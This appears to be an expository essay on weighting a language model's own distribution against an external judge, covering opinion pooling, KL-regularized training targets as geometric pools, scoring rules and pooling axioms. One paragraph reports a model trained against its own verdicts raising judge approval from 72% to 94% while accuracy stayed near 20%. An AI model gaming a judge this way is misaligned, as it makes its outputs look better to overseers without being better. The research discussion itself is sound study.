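# How much weight to give a policy's own distribution and an external judge

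## Policies, judges and ways of pooling opinions

Opinion pooling combines several probability distributions over the same possibilities into one. For example, a government may want a single figure when the members of a panel of climate experts give different probabilities to the same event. The simplest solution is a weighted average. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to a 1961 paper by Stone and perhaps as far back as Laplace.

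The same problem arises in systems that generate replies and then score them. A language model gives a probability to every possible reply, a second source gives each reply a score, and some rule must combine the two into one distribution over replies. A common rule rewards high scores and penalizes moving away from the model's own distribution. The result has the form of a geometric pool, which multiplies distributions instead of averaging them, although the weights here need not sum to one.

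### The two sources

A policy is a probability distribution over possible answers or actions, given a prompt or situation. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a language model is a policy in this sense, because it assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens, the fragments of text from which it builds a reply. Here "the policy", written p, means the starting policy, before anyone consults the judge. Many papers call it the reference policy.

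A judge is any outside source that scores answers. It may be a reward model (a network fitted to human comparisons between answers), a verifier (such as a program that checks a result) or a human rater. Its score for an answer y is r(y).

The running example is a question with three possible answers, A, B and C. The policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The judge gives them scores 0, 1 and 2, so the less probable an answer is under the policy, the higher its score.

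Scores are not probabilities, and their zero point may mean nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows why for reward models. In the usual model of human comparisons, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point gap gives it an 88% chance. Scores of 10, 11 and 12 would therefore fit the comparisons as well as 0, 1 and 2. The size of the gaps does matter, and doubling every score amounts to doubling the judge's influence.

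### Why neither source is enough

One could sample from the policy and ignore the judge. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how much accuracy this loses for a small language model by drawing 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school mathematics problems. A single draw was right 20.9% of the time. The most frequent of the 32 answers was right 45.5% of the time, so the correct answer was often the most likely one even when much of the probability was on other answers. A perfect verifier choosing among the same 32 answers reached 77.2%. The policy spread its probability across many answers on some problems and favored a wrong answer on others, and a good judge could correct many errors of both kinds.

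Hou then flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. With one verdict in ten flipped, its choices were right 53.1% of the time. With three in ten flipped, accuracy fell to 28.7%, well below that of a majority vote without a verifier. A verifier that checked only the answer's format scored 21.3%, about the same as a single draw.

Real judges fall somewhere between these cases. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) collected 32 attempts by a small model at each of 100 command-line tasks. A single attempt succeeded 42% of the time, and at least one of the 32 succeeded on 85% of the tasks. The best judge they compared, a much stronger model, picked a successful attempt on 64.6% of the tasks, achieving about half of the possible improvement over a single attempt. Human judges are inconsistent too. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which raters agreed with one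 another only 68% and 72% of the time.

A judge can also be exploitable, which is a worse problem than random error. Optimizing against such a judge finds answers that score well without being good. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts, and the approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed near 20%.

Another objection to following the score alone is that the model would lose its variety. In the running example, the distribution with the highest expected score puts probability 1 on C, even if C leads B by only a thousandth of a point. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and argue that the loss of variety would be undesirable even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. They concede that in translation or summarization there is a case for caring only about the single best output, though even there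 a full distribution usefully shows how uncertain the model is.

The gold reward, the true quality that the judge's score only approximates, is what ultimately matters. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) calls it the true reward and calls the judge's score the proxy reward. The gold reward is rarely available in full, so experimenters sometimes use a fixed reward model in its place. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which the gold reward rose and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point.

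### Distance, evidence and accuracy

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new distribution q and the starting policy p it is the expected log-ratio of the two, with the expectation taken under q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

All logarithms here are natural. Suppose q gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Then KL(q‖p) is 0.3·log(0.5) + 0 + 0.4·log(4), or about 0.35. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, and in this example KL(p‖q) is 0.28.

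Training maximizes the expected score minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ is the KL coefficient. With λ = 1, staying at p gives 0.5, since the divergence is zero. Moving to q gives 1.1 − 0.35 = 0.75. Putting all the probability on C gives 2 − log(10), or about −0.30. The moderate move to q therefore gives the highest value of the three.

A likelihood is a function L that gives, for each answer y, the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if y were correct. Updating on the evidence means multiplying p(y) by L(y) and rescaling so that the results sum to one. If the evidence has probability 0.2 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.8 under C, the running example's policy becomes roughly 0.46, 0.23 and 0.31. Only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the result. The exponential of a judge's score can replace L(y) in this formula even though the score is not a likelihood, and *Unifying ICL,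 SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) therefore uses the term "pseudo-likelihood".

Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), are often easier to work with than probabilities for yes/no questions, because updating on evidence becomes addition. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds 0, a probability of 0.8 has log-odds log(4) = 1.39, and a probability of 0.3 has log-odds −0.85.

A source is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true. The small model that Suvarna and colleagues studied was not calibrated. When they asked it before each task for its chance of success, its average answer was 38 percentage points above its actual success rate of 42%. A stated confidence differs from the probability with which a policy generates an answer, but the same test applies to both. A calibrated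 source can still be uninformative. For example, a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict which days will be wet.

The log score of a probability forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The policy in the running example scores log(0.6) = −0.51 if A is correct and log(0.1) = −2.30 if C is correct. Higher is better, and confident mistakes are heavily penalized. If the correct answer follows the frequencies q, a forecaster who reports p instead of q loses KL(q‖p) per question on average, which is 0.35 for the two distributions above.

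### Three pools

Dietrich and List compare three ways of combining distributions. For two sources p₁ and p₂ the definitions are:

- **Linear pool:** w₁·p₁(y) + w₂·p₂(y), with non-negative weights that sum to one.
- **Geometric pool:** c · p₁(y)^w₁ · p₂(y)^w₂, again with non-negative weights that sum to one. The constant c makes the probabilities add up. Another name is the logarithmic opinion pool.
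- **Multiplicative pool:** c · p₀(y) · p₁(y) · p₂(y), with every weight equal to one. Here p₀ is a fixed "calibrating" distribution, a term unrelated to calibration in the sense above. If p₀ is uniform, it drops out.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) illustrates the rules with two reports about a yes/no question, one giving "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.8. The results below use equal weights and a uniform p₀.

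| Pool | Value for "yes" before rescaling | Value for "no" before rescaling | Pooled probability of "yes" | Log score if "yes" | Log score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Geometric | √(0.3·0.8) = 0.49 | √(0.7·0.2) = 0.37 | 0.57 | −0.57 | −0.84 |
| Multiplicative | 0.3·0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7·0.2 = 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.46 | −1.00 |

All three pools are above one half, so they lead to the same yes-or-no decision, although their log scores differ. Tammet and colleagues conclude that accuracy at a single threshold can hide real differences between pooling rules.

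The multiplicative and geometric pools both give pooled log-odds of the form w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂, where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-odds of the two reports. Both weights are 1 in the multiplicative pool and 1/2 in the geometric pool. The reports 0.3 and 0.8 have log-odds of −0.85 and 1.39. Their sum is 0.54, which corresponds to the multiplicative result of 0.63. Half the sum is 0.27, which corresponds to the geometric result of 0.57. The linear pool does not have this form.

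The difference is larger when the sources agree. Given two reports of 0.8, the linear and geometric pools return 0.8, while the multiplicative pool returns 0.94. The right answer depends on whether the two sources used the same evidence or separate evidence. Dietrich and List make this their main reason for choosing between the geometric and multiplicative pools.

A geometric pool multiplies probabilities, so if any source with positive weight gives an answer probability zero, the pool does too. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as a "veto effect". A linear pool still gives the answer a positive probability if another source with positive weight does. When a policy is combined with a judge, only the policy can veto an answer, because a finite score from the judge can't raise a probability from zero or lower a positive one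 to zero.

### Notation

To enter a pool, the judge's scores have to become a distribution. The standard method is to exponentiate them and rescale. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and then probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The general target that combines policy and judge is

p(y)^a · exp( b · r(y) ), rescaled to sum to one.

The exponent a is the policy weight and b is the judge weight. With a = 1 and b = 0, the target is the policy itself. As b grows with a held fixed, the target concentrates on the highest-scoring answer among those to which the policy gives nonzero probability. Setting a = 0 removes the effect of differences in the policy's probabilities, and raising a above 1 amplifies it. The standard KL-regularized objective with penalty coefficient λ corresponds to a = 1 and b = 1/λ.

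The literature uses the symbol β in two opposite ways. Korbak and colleagues, Zhao, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* use it for the KL coefficient, here λ, so a larger β gives the judge less weight. Aminian and colleagues use it for the judge weight itself, here b. So do Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, with α for the policy weight and λ for the KL coefficient. A value of β = 0.1 therefore means b = 10 in some papers and b = 0.1 in others. Papers of both kinds call β a "temperature", so that word doesn't show which meaning is intended. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by writing the judge weight as η and calling it an "inverse temperature".

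Wang and colleagues justify the penalized objective by observing that neither the policy nor the judge is perfect. This is a reason to combine them, but it leaves three questions about how. The first is why one should multiply the two distributions rather than average them. The second is what the exponents a and b should be if one multiplies, given how reliable the two sources are and how much their evidence and errors overlap. The third is whether estimating the exponents from data removes more error than it adds when those quantities are not known in advance.

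## How a KL penalty produces a geometric pool

Exactly one policy maximizes the standard training objective, expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. That policy is a geometric pool, with probabilities proportional to the starting policy's probabilities multiplied by an exponential of the score.

The formula, which physicists call the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, lists later derivations in control theory and reinforcement learning and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Wang and colleagues trace it to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975.

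### Deriving the target

Let π be any candidate policy, and let E_π stand for the average over answers drawn from π. The objective is

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − λ · KL(π‖p)

The KL divergence is itself an average under π, of log(π(y)/p(y)), so both terms fit inside one average:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) − λ · log( π(y)/p(y) ) ]

Taking out a factor of −λ, and writing r/λ as the logarithm of exp(r/λ), gives

J(π) = −λ · E_π[ log( π(y) / ( p(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) ) ) ]

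This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the products p(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) do not sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which defines the target:

π\*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Substituting Z·π\*(y) for the product leaves

J(π) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique maximizer, and the highest attainable value is λ·log Z. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result by rewriting the objective in the same way. The argument needs no calculus because it relies only on the non-negativity of KL divergence, as Dymetman emphasizes.

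In the running example with λ = 1, the three products are 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74. They sum to 2.15, so the target gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and the maximum of the objective is log(2.15) = 0.77. The moderate move to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which scored 0.75 earlier, was close to that maximum. Staying at p falls short by 0.27, and putting all the probability on C falls short by 1.07. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls this shortfall the regret of a policy. It always equals λ·KL(π‖π\*).

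The formula is easiest to interpret when the judge is a verifier that gives 1 to valid answers and 0 to the rest. The target then multiplies the probability of every valid answer by exp(1/λ) before rescaling, which adds 1/λ to the log-odds of a valid answer. If a policy gives valid answers 20% of the time, its log-odds are −1.39. With λ = 0.5 the target has log-odds of 0.61 and gives valid answers 65% of the time, and with λ = 0.1 it does so more than 99.9% of the time. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as λ goes to zero the target approaches the starting policy conditioned on validity, where invalid answers have zero probability and valid ones keep their relative probabilities. Drawing answers from p and discarding those that fail the check would produce samples from that limit.

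Trained models often lose more variety than this limit suggests. Dymetman attributes the loss to the gap between the target and what a model can represent. If training can reach only some policies, the best of them under the objective is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π\*), and it may not resemble π\* closely. His toy example has five answers, three of them valid. One candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and keeps the valid answers in their original proportions. A second is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Once λ falls below about 0.06, the second candidate has the higher objective value, although the first is far closer to the target in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). A small λ can therefore cause collapse even when the target is diverse.

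Reaching the target can also take many samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study a simple class of policies and a learner that can only draw samples from them. The number of samples the learner needs grows at least in proportion to the largest ratio π\*(y)/p(y), up to a cap of exp(R/λ), where R is the highest possible score. In the running example the largest ratio is only 3.4, for answer C. It can be very large when the judge most favors an answer that the starting policy almost never gives.

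### Changing the policy weight

The target has a = 1 because the penalty KL(π‖p) brings in log p(y) exactly once. To obtain a different exponent, Wang and colleagues add a multiple of log p(y) to the score. Dividing the original objective by λ and writing b for 1/λ, their version is

E_π[ b · r(y) + (a − 1) · log p(y) ] − KL(π‖p)

The penalty contributes one copy of log p(y), and the new term contributes a − 1 more. The rewriting above still works, with p(y)^a · exp(b·r(y)) in place of the earlier product. The new term rewards answers to which the policy already assigns high probability when a is above 1, and penalizes them when a is below 1.

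The same term appears when one samples from the target instead of training toward it. The method draws n candidates from p and picks one with probability proportional to exp((a − 1)·log p(y) + b·r(y)). The exponent on p is a − 1 rather than a because drawing the candidates from p already contributes one factor of p. Wang and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the target and the resulting distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

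The running example looks like this for several choices of weights:

| Policy weight a | Judge weight b | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The last four rows all rank B first, C second and A third. The ranking depends only on the sums a·log p(y) + b·r(y), and multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change their order. In this example, A comes first when b/a is below 0.69, B comes first between 0.69 and 1.10, and C comes first above 1.10. The common scale of the weights determines how sharply the target concentrates on the top-ranked option.

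A system that always outputs its top answer therefore needs only the ratio b/a, while one that samples its answers also needs the scale. The standard objective can't set the two separately, because lowering λ both gives the judge more influence on the ranking and raises the sum of the weights. The tempered objective has a second parameter, which makes it possible to trust the judge more without making the output more deterministic.

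### The judge as a second distribution

Exponentiating the judge's scores and rescaling them, as before, gives the judge's implied distribution,

q(y) = exp(r(y)) / R, where R is the sum of exp(r(y)) over all answers.

In the running example q is (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). Since exp(b·r(y)) equals q(y)^b times a constant, and constants vanish in the rescaling, the target becomes

p(y)^a · q(y)^b, rescaled to sum to one.

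This is the multiplicative pool of p and q, with a uniform calibrating distribution, when a = b = 1, and their geometric pool in the strict sense when a = b = 0.5. Wang and colleagues call the general form a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. They allow any real weights, including a negative b for a judge whose scores tend to fall as true quality rises. Korbak and colleagues exponentiate the score in the same way but treat p as a prior and the other factor as evidence.

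The policy and the judge differ in several respects, although the notation makes them look alike. For instance, rescaling the judge's scores changes q, while adding a constant to all of them does not. If the judge gave scores of 0, 2 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 2, q would become (0.02, 0.12, 0.87), which is much more confident. Keeping the same target would then require halving b, so the weights (1, 1) on the first scale are equivalent to (1, 0.5) on the second.

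A judge weight has no meaning until the score has a unit. Equal weights don't imply equal trust, and whether a and b sum to one depends on the scale chosen for the scores. The policy weight doesn't have this problem because p already consists of probabilities. Some judges' scores do have a unit. For example, in reward models fitted to human comparisons, a one-point gap corresponds to a 73% preference rate among raters. That doesn't mean the preferred answer is 73% likely to be correct. If nearly all raters notice the same trivial flaw, the score gap will be large even though the flaw hardly matters.

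The judge's distribution may also fail to exist. If replies can be of any length and all scores lie between 0 and 1, infinitely many replies each contribute at least 1 to R, so R is infinite and q is undefined. The target with a = 1 still exists, because p sums to 1 and the scores are bounded. Dymetman gives the exact condition for this target, which is that the average of exp(r(y)/λ) under p must be finite. This always holds when scores have an upper limit. With a below 1, the target may not exist even when scores are bounded, since the sum of p(y)^a can diverge when p spreads its probability over a long tail.

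Capping the length of replies makes q well defined, but q can still put almost all its probability on low-scoring replies. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token replies. If one of them scores 10 and all the others score 0, q gives the good reply a probability of about two in a million. The judge's scores are useful for comparing replies that are already reasonably likely under the policy, so q is better understood as a correction to p than as a distribution to sample from on its own.

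### Multiplying as a compromise between distributions

With these cautions in place, one can ask whether multiplying p and q is a good way to combine them. One argument treats pooling as a search for the distribution closest to both sources. Balsubramani (2026), in *Information from coincidences*, proves an identity which implies, for two sources, that the rescaled product p^a·q^b is the unique minimizer of

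a · KL(π‖p) + b · KL(π‖q) + (a + b − 1) · H(π)

Here H(π) is the entropy of π, the average of −log π(y), which is large when π spreads its probability widely. If the weights sum to one, the entropy term vanishes, so the geometric pool in the strict sense is the distribution with the smallest weighted average divergence from its sources. Balsubramani therefore calls it a KL barycenter, or center of mass.

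If the weights sum to more than one, the third term penalizes entropy, which makes the result sharper than a pure compromise. This is why the multiplicative pool turned two reports of 0.8 into 0.94. Two identical sources give p^(a+b), which equals the source only when the weights sum to one. The standard KL-regularized target has a + b − 1 = 1/λ, so it always includes some of this sharpening, and more as the judge's weight grows, but the barycenter result does not justify the sharpening.

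Even for weights that sum to one, the result depends on the direction of the divergence. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, set the two cases side by side. Minimizing the average of KL(π‖source) gives the geometric pool, and minimizing the average of KL(source‖π) gives the linear pool. With equal weights in the running example, the geometric pool is (0.31, 0.36, 0.34) and the linear pool is (0.35, 0.27, 0.38). Each one wins by its own standard:

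| Average divergence | Geometric pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖source) | 0.273 | 0.289 |
| KL(source‖π) | 0.240 | 0.224 |

Under the log score, the expected loss from a wrong report is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the reported one, so each direction of the divergence has a meaning. The geometric pool is the distribution that, if it were true, would give the sources the smallest average loss. The linear pool is the report with the smallest average loss if one of the sources is exactly right and nobody knows which. Someone who believes that either the policy or the judge has the correct distribution, with probabilities equal to the weights, should therefore average the two distributions rather than multiply them.

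That belief is implausible for a policy and a judge of text. In the two-token example above, a linear pool with weight 0.5 on q would emit a nearly random pair of tokens half the time. A product avoids this because p assigns nonsense a tiny probability, which a bounded score can't offset. Razafindralambo and colleagues describe the linear pool as a logical "OR" and the geometric pool as a logical "AND". "AND" is the better fit for a judge whose scores are informative only for plausible answers.

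### Scoring rules and their pools

A second argument starts from how the final forecast will be graded. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The log score and the Brier score are both proper. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) write the Brier score as 2p(y) minus the sum of the squared probabilities, where y is the correct answer. Higher scores are better in this form.

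Neyman and Roughgarden define a pooling method for each proper scoring rule. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes and reports p. The gradient of G at p shows how much the forecaster's score depends on which outcome occurs. Their method, called quasi-arithmetic pooling, takes the weighted average of the gradients at the sources' distributions and finds the distribution where the gradient of G equals that average.

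For the Brier score, G(p) is the sum of the squared probabilities and its gradient is 2p(y), so averaging gradients averages the probabilities and gives the linear pool. For the log score, G(p) is the sum of p(y)·log p(y) and its gradient is log p(y) + 1, so averaging gradients averages the log probabilities, and exponentiating gives the geometric pool. With three or more outcomes, no distribution has the required gradient for some proper scoring rules, but one always exists for the log and Brier scores.

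The method comes with a guarantee. Imagine a forecaster who consults several sources, pays each one its weight times its score, and keeps the score of the final report. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the quasi-arithmetic pool earns the same profit whatever happens, that the profit is positive unless the sources with positive weight agree completely, and that every other report has a lower worst case. The running example, with equal weights on p and q, gives these profits:

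| Scoring rule | Report | If A is correct | If B is correct | If C is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Geometric pool | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Log | Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Brier | Geometric pool | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Brier | Linear pool | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Under the log score, the linear pool makes almost no profit if B is correct, because the two sources differ least on B's probability. The geometric pool's profit is 0.27 whichever answer is correct. This is also its average divergence from the sources in the previous table, so the two arguments for the geometric pool rest on the same quantity.

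Choosing a pool in this way means deciding how much small probabilities matter. As Neyman and Roughgarden explain, someone who uses the log score treats probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 as quite different, while someone who uses the Brier score treats them as nearly the same. In their example, a meteorologist trusts three hurricane models equally, and the models put the chance of a direct hit at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool gives 35% and the geometric pool gives about 31%. If the first model had reported 0.1% instead of 10%, the linear pool would have fallen only to 32%, and the geometric pool to about 8%.

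The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the benchmark is only the weighted average of the sources' scores, which is what one would expect from picking a source at random. Many pools beat that benchmark. Razafindralambo and colleagues consider a family of equally weighted averages that includes the geometric and linear pools and extends past both. Every pool from the geometric to the linear, inclusive, has a log score at least as high as the sources' average, whatever the outcome. This property can fail beyond the geometric end where the sources disagree strongly, and beyond the linear end where they agree. The geometric pool is the only one that also has the best worst case.

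Both theorems also require the weights to sum to one, and the weights in the standard KL-regularized target don't. In the earlier example, the multiplicative pool turns two reports of 0.8 into 0.94. If the answer is "no", each source has a log score of −1.61 and the pool has −2.83, which is worse than both. This can never happen with a geometric pool whose weights sum to one. Any justification for weights with a larger sum has to come from the evidence behind the sources, because these optimization results don't provide one.

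### Reversing the penalty and adding policies

The KL penalty in standard training is KL(π‖p), also called the reverse KL. Some researchers have proposed the forward KL instead, which swaps the arguments and charges λ·KL(p‖π). The new target is not a geometric pool. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so r(y) + λ·p(y)/π(y) has to equal the same constant c for every answer. Solving for π gives

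π(y) = λ · p(y) / (c − r(y))

where c exceeds every score and makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the solution that *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses for the forward penalty. In the running example with λ = 1, c is about 2.21 and the target is (0.27, 0.25, 0.48). The reverse penalty gave (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), so the change of direction moves C from second place to first and B from first to last.

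The forward target also lacks a useful property of the product. In the product, the odds of A against B depend only on those two answers' probabilities and scores. Under the forward penalty, they depend on c as well, and therefore on every other answer's score. If C's score rises from 2 to 10, the ratio of A to B stays at 0.74 under the reverse penalty but moves from 1.09 to 1.80 under the forward penalty, even though the judge's scores for A and B haven't changed.

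The starting policy's veto also disappears. The formula above assumes that p gives every answer some probability. If p(y) is zero, KL(p‖π) contains no term for that answer, so a high enough score can move probability to it. The reverse penalty would be infinite if π gave that answer any probability.

A developer may have several starting policies, such as models trained on different data. The natural extension is to penalize a weighted average of the divergences from each policy, with weights that sum to one. An earlier method optimized a lower bound on this objective instead, which led to a weighted harmonic mean of the policies. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* derives the exact solution. With reverse penalties, the target is the geometric pool of the starting policies multiplied by exp(r(y)/λ). With forward penalties, the linear pool of the policies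 replaces p in the formula with c. Because the weights sum to one, adding policies in the reverse case doesn't by itself reduce the judge's weight relative to their combined weight.

Reverse and forward penalties differ most when one policy gives an answer zero probability. Suppose a second policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and has the same weight as the first. With λ = 1 and reverse penalties, the target is (0.34, 0.66, 0), and no finite score could give C a nonzero probability. With forward penalties, the target is (0.26, 0.35, 0.39), so C is the most likely answer. The reverse result is right if the second policy excludes C because of evidence against it, while the forward result is more reasonable if that policy's training data merely lacked answers like C.

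## Pooling axioms when policy and judge share their evidence

A policy and its judge often learn from the same material. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a starting policy that tends to sound confident when it is right. A reward model will learn that sounding confident is good, and training will reinforce the habit. The policy's probability and the judge's score then both favor a confident reply because of the same correlation between confidence and correctness.

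The optimization arguments for the geometric pool leave out where the opinions came from. Older work starts from axioms about how a pool should respond to evidence and identifies the rules that satisfy them. Two of these axioms suit the case where all sources have the same information and disagree only because they interpret it differently, which Dietrich and List call informational symmetry.

### Updating before or after pooling

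Let F be a rule that turns two distributions p and q into one, where each source gives every answer a positive probability. Let U(p) be the result of updating p on evidence with likelihood L, so that U(p) is proportional to p(y)·L(y). The two axioms are:

- **Unanimity preservation:** F(p, p) = p for every p.
- **External Bayesianity:** F(U(p), U(q)) = U(F(p, q)) for all p and q and every positive likelihood function L.

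Unanimity preservation means that sources with identical distributions pool to that same distribution. External Bayesianity means that when both sources see the same evidence, updating each one before pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. The statistician Albert Madansky introduced this axiom at RAND in 1964. According to RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, the aim is for a group's decisions to look to an outsider like those of a Bayesian.

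A geometric pool satisfies both axioms if its weights sum to one. Updating first and pooling second gives a result proportional to

(p·L)^a · (q·L)^b = p^a · q^b · L^(a+b)

Updating first and then pooling gives p^a · q^b · L^(a+b), while pooling first and then updating gives p^a · q^b · L. These are the same if a + b = 1. For any other sum, L^(a+b) is not proportional to L unless L is constant, so the order changes the result. Unanimity preservation leads to the same condition, because pooling p with itself gives p^a · p^b = p^(a+b).

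In the running example, suppose the policy and the judge both learn something that is four times as likely if C is correct as if A or B is. The policy multiplies its probability for C by 4 and rescales, and the judge's score for C rises by log(4), or 1.39. The pooled probability of C is then:

| Pool | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Geometric, equal weights | 0.67 | 0.67 |
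| KL-regularized target, λ = 1 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The KL-regularized target has a + b = 2, so when both sources update first, it turns the factor of 4 into a factor of 16.

The sum of the weights doesn't matter if the evidence only rules answers out. L is then 0 for some answers and 1 for the rest, and raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it. If a test proves C wrong, the KL-regularized target gives A and B probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58 in either order. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, call the requirement for this kind of evidence Conditionalization. It is weaker than external Bayesianity, which also covers evidence that only shifts the odds.

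"The same evidence" has to mean the same change in the odds. Two sources that both double the odds of C against B have seen the same evidence, but two that both set the probability of C to one half usually have not, since they may have started from different probabilities. Jeffrey conditioning is a standard method of updating on evidence that makes nothing certain. With this reading of "the same evidence", *Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity* (Wagner, 2009) shows that the External Bayesianity axiom is equivalent to pooling and Jeffrey conditioning giving the same result in either order.

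### How far the axioms determine the pool

It is easy to show that geometric pools satisfy the axioms, but showing that no other rule does takes further assumptions. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proves that, under regularity conditions, the only externally Bayesian formula is the geometric pool with non-negative weights that sum to one. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all externally Bayesian rules and gives conditions under which they reduce to a geometric form.

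Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, set out the side conditions. The main one is that, apart from the normalizing constant, the pooled probability of an answer may depend only on which answer it is and on the probabilities the sources give it. Faria and Smith call this "strong and rather arbitrary", particularly for distributions over several variables. The set of possibilities must also divide into at least four non-negligible parts. The running example has only three answers, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but any realistic set of replies is large enough.

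Under these conditions the pool has the form g(y) · p(y)^a · q(y)^b, rescaled, with a + b = 1. The factor g is fixed in advance and may favor some answers over others. Unanimity preservation removes g, because two identical sources would otherwise pool to g·p instead of p. The weights may be negative in this version. For example, a = 2 and b = −1 satisfies both axioms but treats the judge's opinion as a reason to believe the opposite. Genest's 1984 theorem excludes negative weights, but it applies to continuous quantities, whereas possible replies form a countable set. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) caution in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that results for discrete distributions often carry over to continuous ones, but not always.

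Without the condition on single answers, the axioms allow many more rules. Dietrich and List note that the weights may then vary with the opinions themselves, as long as they stay the same whenever all sources update on common evidence. Such an update multiplies p and q by the same L, so the ratio p(y)/q(y) changes by at most a constant factor, and the weights can depend on how this ratio varies across answers. For example, a rule could give the policy and the judge equal weights when log(p/q) varies by less than 2 across the answers, and otherwise give the policy 0.8 and the judge 0.2. This rule is externally Bayesian and preserves unanimity, and it may seem sensible because it gives the judge less weight when the judge disagrees sharply with the policy.

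Additional axioms exclude such rules and make the geometric pool unique. Dietrich and List consider these axioms technical and "arguably not independently compelling", and conclude that the geometric pool still lacks a fully convincing axiomatic basis.

Russell and colleagues come closer to one by starting from evidence that rules answers out. The variable-weight rule above handles such evidence badly. In the running example, log(p/q) varies by 3.8, so the policy has weight 0.8 and A beats B by 1.43 to 1. If C turns out to be wrong, the variation falls to 1.7, the weights become equal, and B beats A by 1.17 to 1. Ruling out C reverses the order of A and B, although neither source's odds between them have changed.

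Under conditionalization, the pooled odds between two answers can depend only on each source's odds between those two, since evidence could rule out every other answer. Russell and colleagues add neutrality (relabeling the answers relabels the pool in the same way) and continuity. Neutrality implies that one function gives the pooled odds for every pair of answers. The odds of A against C are the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, so the function must turn products into products. The only continuous functions that do so are products of powers, which gives the geometric form.

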